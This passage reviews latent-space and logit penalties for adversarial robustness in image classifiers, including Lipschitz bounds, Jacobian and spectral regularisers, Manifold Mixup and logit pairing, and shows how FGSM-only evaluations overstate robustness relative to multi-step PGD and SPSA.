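An attack succeeds if it can move a picture's features across the gap between classes, however wide that gap is. Another family of penalties aims to limit this movement by training the network so that small changes to the pixels cause only small changes in the features. If the movement has a strict limit, robustness follows from a short proof. In practice, most of these penalties only reduce the network's average sensitivity at the training pictures, which is a much weaker property. Testing with FGSM is a poor way to distinguish this from a strict limit.

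### A margin that no attack can cross

Suppose that changing any picture by a Euclidean distance r never moves its features by more than L times r. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. The gap between the logits of classes i and j is

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h(x) + b_i − b_j

where w_i is the row of the last layer's weights for class i. The terms b_i and b_j are the same for every picture, so an attack can change the gap only by moving the features h(x). The change is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ times the distance the features move, and it reaches that value only if they move exactly along w_i − w_j.

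The attacker's budget limits each pixel separately, so it has to be converted to a Euclidean distance. Changing all d pixel values by ε gives a total length of ε√d, and therefore

change in z_i − z_j ≤ ‖w_i − w_j‖ · L · ε√d

If the true class leads every other class by more than this amount, no change within the budget can alter the label. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, so ε√d is about 1.74 when ε = 8/255. If L and ‖w_i − w_j‖ are both 1, any image with a margin above 1.74 is provably safe from FGSM, AutoAttack and any other attack within the budget.

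In the four-pixel network, L is 2, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is about 7.07 and ε√d is 2ε, so the gap can change by at most 28.3ε. The example picture has a margin of 1, so its label is safe up to a budget of 9/255. The label actually changes just below 13/255. The bound is loose because it allows for one feature falling while the other rises, but here only the first feature moves.

In deep networks, the bound is usually far more conservative than this. The conversion to Euclidean distance assumes that the features respond evenly to all the pixels. If they respond to only one, the attack's effect on them is 55 times smaller than the bound allows for on CIFAR-10. The smallest valid L is also very hard to compute, and the easy substitute is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. For 17 layers that can each double a distance, this product is 131,072, even if no real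 change is doubled by every layer. With ‖w_i − w_j‖ = 1 and a margin of 10, the guarantee would then not cover even a change of 1/255 to a single pixel value.

### Why a low average is no guarantee

The bound requires limiting the network's sensitivity everywhere in the box of allowed pictures around the test picture. A typical penalty instead averages ‖J(x)‖² over the training pictures, where J is the Jacobian and ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

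An average can hide a few very sensitive pictures. Suppose 99 pictures have a maximum slope of 0.1 and one has a slope of 10. The root mean square is about 1, so a margin of 1.74 would seem enough, but the sensitive picture could need 17.4.

Even a slope near zero at every training picture would not be enough. Let t be the share of the budget that an attacker has spent in some direction, and let one feature be

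tanh(20(t − 0.5))

At the original picture, where t = 0, the slope is less than one millionth. By t = 1, the feature has jumped from almost −1 to almost +1. The penalty is still close to zero because it depends only on the slope at t = 0.

FGSM also uses only the gradient at the original image. Shrinking every entry of that gradient by the same factor would not weaken the attack, because the signs would stay the same. But if training flattens the loss in the most harmful directions at that image and leaves it rising steeply nearby, weaker features will determine the signs, and FGSM may step in the wrong direction. A higher score under FGSM can therefore come from a network that responds less to changes in the input, or from one whose loss is flat only at the original image. PGD with random starts is more likely to distinguish the two.

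Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that penalising the gradient gave some protection even against iterated attacks, so a penalty applied only at the training images can also make the network less sensitive to changes around them. How far this effect extends has to be measured for each network.

### Jacobian and graph penalties

In 2018, Daniel Jakubovitz and Raja Giryes proposed a second stage of training that penalises ‖J‖, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits. Unlike the Jacobian of the features, this Jacobian includes the last layer, so shrinking the features and enlarging that layer's weights to compensate doesn't lower the penalty. To first order, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2 · ‖J‖ times the Euclidean length of the perturbation. This resembles the Lipschitz bound but holds only while the network is nearly linear.

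Tests of the method used FGSM, DeepFool and an attack that changes a few influential pixels. FGSM and DeepFool both follow local gradients, which the penalty changes directly.

A different approach compares pictures with one another. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020) describes each layer's latent space as a graph in which every picture is a point and lines join the pictures with the most similar features. In a trained network, the deeper layers have fewer lines between pictures of different classes, because the network gradually separates the classes.

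Rosar Kos Lassance, Vincent Gripon and Antonio Ortega proposed a regulariser called Laplacian networks. It penalises large changes, from one layer to the next, in the distances between images of different classes. A layer that sharply increases these distances may also enlarge an attacker's perturbation, so separating the classes gradually over many layers might make the network more robust. They tested the method against FGSM and DeepFool, and combined it with PGD training.

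The graph contains only training images, and two images from different classes usually differ by many times the attacker's budget. The penalty therefore controls how much the network magnifies large differences between images, but a layer could still sharply magnify the small changes an attacker can make to a single image. FGSM and DeepFool are weak tests of whether that happens. When the regulariser is combined with PGD training, much of the robustness may come from that training, so the useful comparison is with PGD training alone.

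### The spectral regulariser of 2024

In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) wanted features that would stay robust when reused for a new task. Reusing them this way means replacing the last layer with a newly trained one, so the original training can only protect the layers before it.

They start from a version of the Lipschitz bound, extending a 2017 result by Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko. For a picture of class c, the Euclidean distance to the nearest adversarial example of class k is at least

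(z_c − z_k) / (‖w_c − w_k‖ · max ‖J‖₂)

where ‖J‖₂ is the most that the Jacobian can stretch any direction, and the maximum is over a ball around the picture. Searching the whole ball is slow, so they first replace the maximum with the value at the picture itself. They then replace that value with a product of terms, one for each layer, and finally penalise a sum instead of the product:

(γ/2) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_m²)

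Here σ_l is the largest singular value of layer l's weights (the most the layer can stretch a distance), and m is the number of layers before the last. The training procedure keeps a running estimate of each σ_l, so the penalty takes little compute.

The second replacement can restore the guarantee that the first loses. The weights are the same for every picture, so the product of the σ_l limits the stretching everywhere, provided that no activation function has a slope above 1. One could multiply these values after training and check each picture's margin, but for a deep network the resulting bound would usually be too loose to be useful. The penalty also doesn't limit the last layer's weights, which could grow and cancel the benefit of smaller feature movements.

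An earlier penalty, by Yuichi Yoshida and Takeru Miyato, also covers the last layer. Yang and colleagues compared the two on a toy problem with four points. The earlier penalty mostly shrank the last layer and hardly changed the decision boundary, while the new one moved the boundary away from the points.

On real pictures, they measured robustness with the Tangent Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels to search for the nearest picture that the network labels differently. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, the new penalty increased the average distance to that picture more than the older penalty did, and reduced accuracy less. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally, and both improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

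The gain was small in self-supervised training, where the network learns features without labels, and larger in transfer learning. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then adjusted it to CIFAR-10, where every version reached about 96% accuracy. The most robust version used the penalty only during the ImageNet training. Adding it during the adjustment usually made the network less robust.

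Yang and colleagues describe the result as black-box robustness. The bound doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so the restriction to black-box attacks comes from the test. A label-only attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading ones can't affect it, and in that respect this evidence is better than an FGSM score. But the attack may miss closer adversarial examples that a white-box search would find, so the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

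Average distances also don't show how many pictures would survive an L∞ attack at 8/255, because a few very robust pictures can raise the average without protecting the vulnerable ones. This doesn't seem to have happened on CIFAR-10, at least, since most of the improvement was in pictures that had been close to the boundary. Yang and colleagues left a full comparison with adversarial training to future work.

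### Latent Conjugate Regularization

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, study sensitivity by analogy with the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed. They treat a picture and its loss gradient as a similar pair, and derive a lower limit on the product of two measures of spread. They interpret this limit as a reason why a classifier can't be both very accurate near its decision boundary and insensitive to small changes.

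The inequality is standard, but it doesn't force the loss gradient to be large. In the derivation, the spread on the sensitivity side has two parts, one from the gradient and one from relative changes in the loss. Dividing the loss by 1,000 makes the gradient 1,000 times smaller but leaves the relative changes the same, and the inequality still holds. The theory is therefore weak support for the regulariser, which has to be judged on its results.

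Latent Conjugate Regularization (LCR) works in the space of logits and trains a network in two stages:

1. An auxiliary network P, the projector, learns to turn the pixel gradient of an already trained classifier into a vector with one entry per class.
2. With P fixed, the main classifier trains on the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the angle between its logits and the projected gradient.

For each picture, the method computes

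c = |cos(z(x), P(∇ₓL))|

and the penalty is

λ · (average c over misclassified pictures − average c over correctly classified pictures)

Training therefore lowers c for pictures the network gets wrong and raises it for those it gets right. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main experiments, which use the cosine between the raw picture and its gradient. In those experiments, the cosine falls towards zero for correctly classified pictures during training, and Zhang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of fragility.

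The penalty also has no term that penalises large gradients, so it doesn't directly lower L in the Lipschitz bound. It doesn't limit the scale of the logits either, because a cosine doesn't depend on vector length. The outputs can therefore still saturate, which can make gradients round to zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested LCR with FGSM at 8/255 on two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) and a small transformer (ViT-Tiny). They don't name the dataset for this experiment, but the architectures and clean accuracies match their CIFAR-10 experiments.

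| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, LCR | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.12% | 88.35% | 6.84% | 29.14% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.39% | 85.88% | 8.10% | 13.71% |
| ViT-Tiny | 81.14% | 80.45% | 4.39% | 8.81% |

LCR raised ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM by 22.3 points and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 3.8 points. The other two networks gained far less under attack, and DenseNet-121 lost almost as much accuracy on clean pictures as it gained under attack. Even for ResNet-18, FGSM fooled the regularised network on at least two thirds of the pictures it had classified correctly without the attack.

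Zhang and colleagues ran no multi-step attack on these networks, so the true robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 could be anywhere from 0% to 29.14%. A network can score this high without a defence. Hua and colleagues' undefended AlexNet scored 30.5% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, but 0.1% under 20-step PGD.

Zhang and colleagues call the 29% competitive, and argue that standard regularisers such as dropout typically bring negligible improvement under FGSM. But Zhai and Zhang found that dropout alone raised their CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM from 25.1% to 46.5% at a budget of 0.05. The claimed saving in computation over adversarial training can be large only relative to multi-step training, because LCR needs a pixel gradient for every batch, which is also the main extra computation in FGSM training.

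### A warning from the same paper

ConjMask, the main method in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, changes the training pictures instead of penalising the latent space. It finds the pixels where the picture and its gradient have the largest product, and partly replaces them with random noise. It does this only for pictures that the network gets wrong or labels with very low confidence. Unlike LCR, ConjMask was tested with multi-step attacks. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

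| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask with a logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

ConjMask appeared far more robust than TRADES under two multi-step attacks, but changing the attack's loss function reduced its accuracy to 1.28%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.28%, because an adversarial example counts whichever loss the attack used. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the difference as robustness that depends on the attack's loss.

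They also point out that the network receives unaltered pictures at test time and contains no mechanism for hiding gradients. That rules out some kinds of gradient masking, but a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. The 76-point difference between the two versions of Auto-PGD suggests that this network did.

Adding the logit penalty helped, though by less than the last column suggests. Zhang and colleagues compare its 43.29% accuracy with 42.27% for TRADES, but their other attack had already reduced its accuracy to 36.92%. The lowest figure is the relevant one, and using whichever attack works on each image could lower it further.

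LCR is a different method from ConjMask and may not fail in the same way, but both came from the same theory, and ConjMask passed much harder tests than FGSM before it failed. An ordinary PGD run would therefore not be enough to establish LCR's robustness. The evaluation would need to include at least an attack on the logits ratio and one that uses no gradients.

### PMH and matching features under noise

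Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that ordinary training leaves networks needlessly sensitive because the loss rewards correct labels but does not penalise how far the features move when the input changes. The proof covers a simple linear model with Gaussian data. If a direction in the input helps to predict the label, it must influence the features of a network that minimises its error. The minimum influence depends on how much the later layers can amplify it.

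Rajput's remedy is called Predictive Matching Hygiene (PMH). It adds random Gaussian noise δ to a picture and penalises the resulting movement of the features:

‖h(x) − h(x + δ)‖²

For small noise with standard deviation σ, the average of this penalty is approximately σ²‖J‖², so PMH penalises the Jacobian with only one extra forward pass. Each epoch takes about 1.3 times as long. PMH applies the penalty at two or three intermediate layers, after scaling the features there to length 1 so that the network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the features. It also keeps the penalty below 30% of the classification loss and trains the network to classify both the clean and noisy pictures.

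Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, even when it changes each pixel more. Suppose the features respond, with slope s, to only one direction in the input, spread evenly over all the pixels. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the features by about 0.1s, because most of the pixel changes cancel. An attack at 4/255 can move them by 0.87s, nearly nine times as far, although 4/255 is less than a sixth of 0.1. A network can therefore become stable under noise and still be sensitive enough to attack.

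The main experiments used a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The comparisons included virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalises changes in the output under a small perturbation chosen, without using the label, to change the output as much as possible. They also included a control, which Rajput calls two-view training, that classifies the same noisy copies as PMH but omits the feature penalty. All the networks in this table used one random seed.

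| Attack | Ordinary | VAT | Noisy copies, no feature penalty | PMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.38% | 79.67% | 80.47% | 81.50% |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 47.29% | 63.36% | 57.86% | 60.69% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | 45.41% | 46.66% | 48.79% | 50.80% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 44.50% | 23.61% | 44.69% | 45.30% |

PMH was 11 points more accurate on clean images than ordinary training, but noisy copies alone accounted for 10 of those points. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline, since Zhang and colleagues' undefended ViT-Tiny reached 81% to 84% on what appears to be the same dataset.

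At 4/255, PMH scored 45.30%, VAT 23.61% and the ordinary network 44.50%. Because the ordinary network did almost as well as PMH, PMH's lead over VAT is little evidence that PMH improves robustness. Rajput attributes the ordinary network's score to its low clean accuracy and acknowledges that the score doesn't reflect real robustness. Low clean accuracy doesn't explain why so many pictures survived the attack, but if the ordinary network's score isn't evidence of robustness, PMH's similar score isn't either.

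FGSM is the more likely problem. Quadrupling the budget from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 2.8 points. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar plateau on Inception v3, but iterated attacks fooled it on more than 99% of pictures. VAT's accuracy, by contrast, fell steadily as the budget grew, as it should when an attack works. FGSM may have found a larger share of the adversarial examples for VAT than for the other networks. If so, the ranking at 4/255 could reverse under PGD.

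The contribution of the feature penalty itself is the difference between PMH and the control, which is 2.8 points at 1/255, 2.0 at 2/255 and 0.6 at 4/255. Rajput puts the variation between runs at about 3 points, so a single run can't distinguish any of these gains, or VAT's 2.7-point lead over PMH at 1/255, from chance.

On noisy images (σ = 0.1), the control scored 74.40% and PMH 74.16%, so the penalty brought no improvement there either. It reduced the features' average sensitivity, as it was designed to, but had no clear effect on accuracy under noise or FGSM. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian was 34.58 for the ordinary network, 13.09 for the control and 8.08 for PMH.

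Rajput also trained a network on PGD examples at 4/255. It had the lowest Jacobian norm of all, 2.99, but separated the classes least well on clean pictures. The typical distance within a class divided by the distance between class centres was 1.35 for this network, 1.09 for the ordinary one and 0.90 for PMH. Rajput presents the high ratio as a weakness of adversarial training. It may matter little for resistance to attack, since PGD training is the best-supported defence in this comparison and tight clusters have repeatedly failed to stop strong attacks.

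Rajput uses PGD here to train a network, while the adversarial results for PMH come from FGSM. The paper calls these results a by-product and puts adversarial robustness outside its main scope. This is fair, because the results show that PMH's robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 45.30%, but do not establish whether it is higher than the ordinary network's.

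## Mixing hidden states and pairing logits

Smoothing a network's later layers can also make it less erratic. Manifold Mixup trains the network on blends of two images' hidden states, and logit pairing penalises differences between two images' logits. Both led to high accuracy under FGSM or short PGD attacks. Longer attacks removed most of that accuracy, and what remained was mainly in networks that had also trained on attacked images.

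### Blending two pictures inside the network

Mixup, a method from 2017, blends two training pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending into the hidden layers. Each training step has five parts:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a short list that includes the input.
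2. Run a batch of pictures through the network up to that layer.
3. Draw a number λ between 0 and 1, and replace each hidden state with the blend λh_k(x_i) + (1 − λ)h_k(x_j), where x_j is another picture from the batch.
4. Run the blended states through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss against the blended label λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j, and update every layer, including those before layer k.

Verma and colleagues usually drew λ from a distribution that favours even blends. If k is always the input layer, the method is ordinary mixup. The blending takes almost no computation.

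One explanation of the effect of mixing hidden states starts with conflicting labels. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with two cats at 0 and 2 and a dog at 4. The even blend of the first cat and the dog lies at 2 and is labelled "half cat, half dog". But the second cat is also at 2, and it is labelled "cat". The later layers can give only one answer at that point, so they can't fit both labels. If the earlier layers move both cats to 0, the conflict disappears.

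With more dimensions, the cats can still differ from one another, but only in directions that don't point towards other classes. Verma and colleagues show that avoiding all conflicts confines each class to a flat subspace whose dimension is the number of hidden units minus the number of classes, plus one. For 12 hidden units and ten classes, that leaves three dimensions. They trained an MNIST network with a 12-unit layer and measured how much the features of each class varied in each direction. Manifold Mixup greatly reduced most of the smaller variations, while ordinary mixup had no consistent effect.

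### High accuracy under FGSM, almost none under PGD

On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18) had 36.3% accuracy under FGSM after ordinary training, 71.5% with ordinary mixup and 77.5% with Manifold Mixup. An early version of the paper gives the budget as 0.03. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, accuracy was 40.7% with ordinary mixup and 45.0% with Manifold Mixup. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Manifold Mixup raised accuracy from 21.5% to 65.9%, at a budget the paper doesn't state.

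Verma and colleagues compared these figures with a published PGD-trained network, which scored 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on SVHN. Manifold Mixup seemed to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 21 points. In the early version, only thermometer encoding scored higher, and its apparent robustness came largely from masked gradients.

Verma and colleagues did not expect general robustness, because their method trains the network only along lines between real examples and an attacker can move a picture in any direction. They report that it did not significantly improve robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD, although they list better robustness to adversarial examples among its benefits in their conclusion. They also ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the total change, which reduced accuracy to 0%, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. But an unlimited attack can succeed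 even when the gradients are unreliable within the usual limit.

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) later reported multi-step results for the same architecture. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, converted from error rates to accuracies.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
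| Mixup of pixels | 95.6% | 61.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.9% | 62.4% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| PGD training | 85.9% | 51.4% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| PGD training with Manifold Mixup | 89.7% | 57.5% | 44.2% | 38.2% |

A network trained with Manifold Mixup was 11 percentage points more accurate than a PGD-trained one under FGSM, but nearly 37 points less accurate under 20-step PGD. FGSM had failed to find adversarial examples that existed for at least 60% of the test images on the Manifold Mixup network.

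Flat class representations don't seem to be what makes a network robust, either. Lamb and colleagues measured how many directions the features of each MNIST digit varied in by dividing the sum of the singular values by the largest one. Averaged over the ten digits, this measure was about 3.3 for an ordinary network, 2.4 with Manifold Mixup and 5.4 with PGD training. PGD training therefore made the classes less flat, though it has by far the best record against strong attacks.

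### Mixing during adversarial training

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* is named after the method in the last row of the table. At each step, the method computes the Manifold Mixup loss on a clean batch, attacks the batch with seven-step PGD, computes the same loss on the attacked pictures, and averages the two losses. The baseline also trains on both clean and attacked pictures, so the comparison isolates the effect of mixing.

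Mixing hidden states raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points. It beat plain PGD training by 6.1 points under FGSM and 2.0 under seven-step PGD, but trailed it by 0.8 under 20-step PGD. Lamb and colleagues claim only that robustness stays at the same level, and their results mostly support this. With a budget of 5/255 and 1,000 steps, accuracy was 56.4% with mixing and 56.2% without; at 10/255, it was 23.0% with mixing and 25.3% without. Mixing pixels instead of hidden states preserved robustness less well on SVHN, where a larger network lost about five points under 20-step PGD.

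They also tested transferred attacks, which were weaker than white-box ones. Their PGD attacks started from the original picture, so random restarts or AutoAttack might lower accuracy further. The gain in clean accuracy is well supported, but the claim that it does not reduce robustness needs a stronger test.

### Three penalties on the logits

The logits are the last representation before the output, so a penalty on them also constrains the last layer's weights, as Jakubovitz and Giryes's Jacobian penalty does.

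Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three such penalties. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a term to adversarial training that compares each picture x_i with its attacked copy x̃_i. For a batch of m pictures, the loss is

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ_i ‖z(x_i) − z(x̃_i)‖²

where J is the usual cross-entropy on clean and attacked pictures. Adversarial training already asks for the same label on both copies. Kannan and colleagues argued that it leaves out a useful fact, which is that the attacked cat resembles this particular cat more than it resembles other cats.

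Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses no attacked pictures. It splits the batch in half and pairs clean pictures at random, usually from different classes:

J_clean + λ · (2/m) · Σ_i ‖z(x_i) − z(x_{i+m/2})‖²

Asking a cat and a lorry to have similar logits makes little sense as a defence, and Kannan and colleagues included it only to find out how much the choice of pairs mattered. To their surprise, it worked well on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that it simply made the logits smaller, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing:

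J_clean + λ · ‖z‖

Both clean methods also added Gaussian noise to the training pictures. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, using a small fraction of the computation needed for adversarial training, which reached 93.2%.

### The ImageNet claim and its first re-test

The main claim was about ImageNet, where nobody had yet trained a network that resisted multi-step attacks. Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 on 53 machines for about six days. They then ran several targeted attacks with budgets of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps, and reported the lowest accuracy. This was 3.9% for adversarial training alone, 1.5% for the earlier one-step training by Kurakin and colleagues, and 27.9% for ALP. With ResNet-101, a residual network, ALP reached 30.2%.

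Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the original evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps at the same budget of 16/255. When the attack targeted a random wrong class, accuracy was 0.6% and the network predicted that class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network's accuracy was also about 0% at this budget.

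Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-test therefore doesn't directly cover the network behind the 27.9% figure. The released network also used cross-entropy only on clean pictures, so attacked pictures affected its training only through the pairing term. The original paper mainly recommended using cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures.

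### The wider re-test

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three penalties, with and without adversarial training, on 1,000 pictures from each of three datasets. They searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starts.

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one starting point, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the default attack took ten steps of 2/255 from one starting point, and the strongest took 400 steps of 4/255 from 100 starting points. The attacks were untargeted on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted a random class on Tiny ImageNet. In the table, "mixed training" means adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images.

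| Dataset and budget | Training method | Clean | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Mixed training | 99.1% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| | Mixed training with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Clean logit pairing | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| | Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
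| | Mixed training | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| | Mixed training with ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| | Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| | Released ALP network | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| | Mixed training | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| | Mixed training with ALP | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The two penalties that use no attacked pictures gave almost no robustness on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing scored higher than mixed adversarial training under the default attack (27.0% to 18.6%), but did far worse under the strongest attack.

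ALP did better, gaining 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet when added to mixed training. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 test pictures and has a sampling error of about one point, so the MNIST gain may be chance. When training used only attacked pictures, ALP changed the final accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points respectively, so it helped only when training also included clean pictures.

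### How an attack can stall without the boundary moving

Shrinking the logits does not in itself protect a picture. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, derive a first-order estimate of the budget needed to change the label from y to k:

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k‖₁

In the four-pixel network, the logits differ by 1 and the gradient of this difference has magnitude 5 at each pixel, so the estimate is 1/(4 × 5) = 0.05, or just under 13/255. Dividing both logits by ten also divides the gradient by ten, so the estimate is 0.1/2, which is still 0.05.

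However, smaller logits can misdirect an attack on the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss pushes up each wrong class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class has a logit of 5, its closest rival 3 and the other eight −5. The rival then receives 99.7% of the upward push. Dividing every logit by 100 leaves the decision boundaries unchanged but cuts the rival's share to 12%, and the rest goes to classes that have little chance of overtaking the true one. An attack that maximises the rival's logit minus the true class's logit avoids this problem.

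A rough loss surface can also stop an attack early. Let t be the share of the budget that an attacker has spent in some direction, and suppose the loss has risen by

t + 0.1 · sin(40t)

with the label changing once the rise exceeds 0.8. The whole budget gives a rise of 1.07, so the picture is vulnerable. An attack with steps of 1/30 of the budget, the default on MNIST, climbs the first ripple and then alternates between t = 1/30 and t = 2/30 forever, with a rise of at most 0.13. With steps of about 0.65, as in the strongest MNIST attack, it passes over the ripples and reaches t = 1 on the second step. FGSM would also succeed here, but on a real picture ripples can change the gradient's signs as well.

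Mosbach and colleagues found that networks trained with CLP and logit squeezing had loss surfaces with many local peaks around the input images. Engstrom and colleagues described the released ALP network's loss surface as "bumpier" than an ordinary network's, and their attacks needed more steps to succeed against it.

To show how much restarts matter, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss reached from each of 10,000 starts for individual MNIST digits. A loss above −ln 0.1, about 2.3, guarantees a wrong label, because the true class then has a probability below 10% and at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability. For some digits, only a small share of starts exceeded this loss, so a single run would usually have failed.

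SPSA, which estimates gradients instead of computing them exactly, was not enough either. Run from one start, it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST. Its estimates are also local, so the same ripples in the loss surface can trap it.

### Why small logits looked like a good sign

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that adversarial training also produces small logits. It reduces the difference between logits, the numerator of their fraction, but reduces the gradients in the denominator much more, so the estimated budget rises. They hoped to get the same effect with less computation by shrinking the logits directly. They report about 50% accuracy under iterated white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

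The penalties depend on noise. On MNIST, a network with strong logit squeezing but no noise scored 0.0% under 40-step PGD, while another with a squeezing strength of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 scored 72.4%. Mosbach and colleagues had used the same nominal settings a year earlier, and their network scored 70.6% under 40-step PGD but only 5.0% under the stronger attack. The 72.4% score is therefore poor evidence that squeezing can replace adversarial training.

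Shafahi and colleagues also found that less noise gave better accuracy under FGSM, while more noise gave better accuracy under iterated attacks. They suggest that more noise makes the network flat farther from each training picture. If so, choosing the noise level by accuracy under FGSM would favour a network that is flat only close to each picture.

### What pairing adds to adversarial training

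Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, asked how much of ALP's benefit comes from pairing and how much from smaller logits. Halving every logit cuts the pairing penalty to a quarter, so ALP also favours small logits. On CIFAR-10, ALP roughly halved the variance of the logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary PGD training gave slightly more than half of ALP's gain against a ten-step PGD attack, but adding it to ALP made the network less robust.

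They then separated the two effects. Their combined method, LRM, uses a pairing term that compares the output probabilities, a separate penalty on the size of the logits, a form of mixup, and label smoothing. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a budget of 0.03. The SPSA figures come from 1,000 images.

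| Training method | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing alone | 86.9% | 54.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| PGD training | 75.8% | 50.5% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| PGD training with ALP | 74.0% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Label smoothing alone had the highest accuracy under FGSM and the lowest under every other attack. Even changing the target for the true class from 1 to 0.99 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD improved much more gradually as the smoothing increased.

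ALP's lead over plain PGD training was 3.1 points under 1,000-step PGD but only 0.7 under SPSA, well within the sampling error. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP and LRM probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 steps of PGD can't detect, but that some of the gain is real. LRM kept a lead of 2.5 points under SPSA but lost 7.3 points of clean accuracy. SPSA missed many adversarial examples in Mosbach and colleagues' tests, so even these small gains may be overestimates.

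## Adding latent penalties to adversarial training

Adversarial logit pairing compares a clean picture with its attacked copy only at the logits. Other methods act on earlier layers, either by perturbing the hidden layers during adversarial training or by penalising how far an attack moves their features. Training on attacked pictures already gives these networks some protection, so a fair test has to measure what the latent term adds.

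### Perturbing the hidden layers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that adversarial perturbations regularised a network best when added to its hidden layers. Their network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues got a different result with units whose outputs have no upper limit, because the networks made their hidden activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size had little effect.

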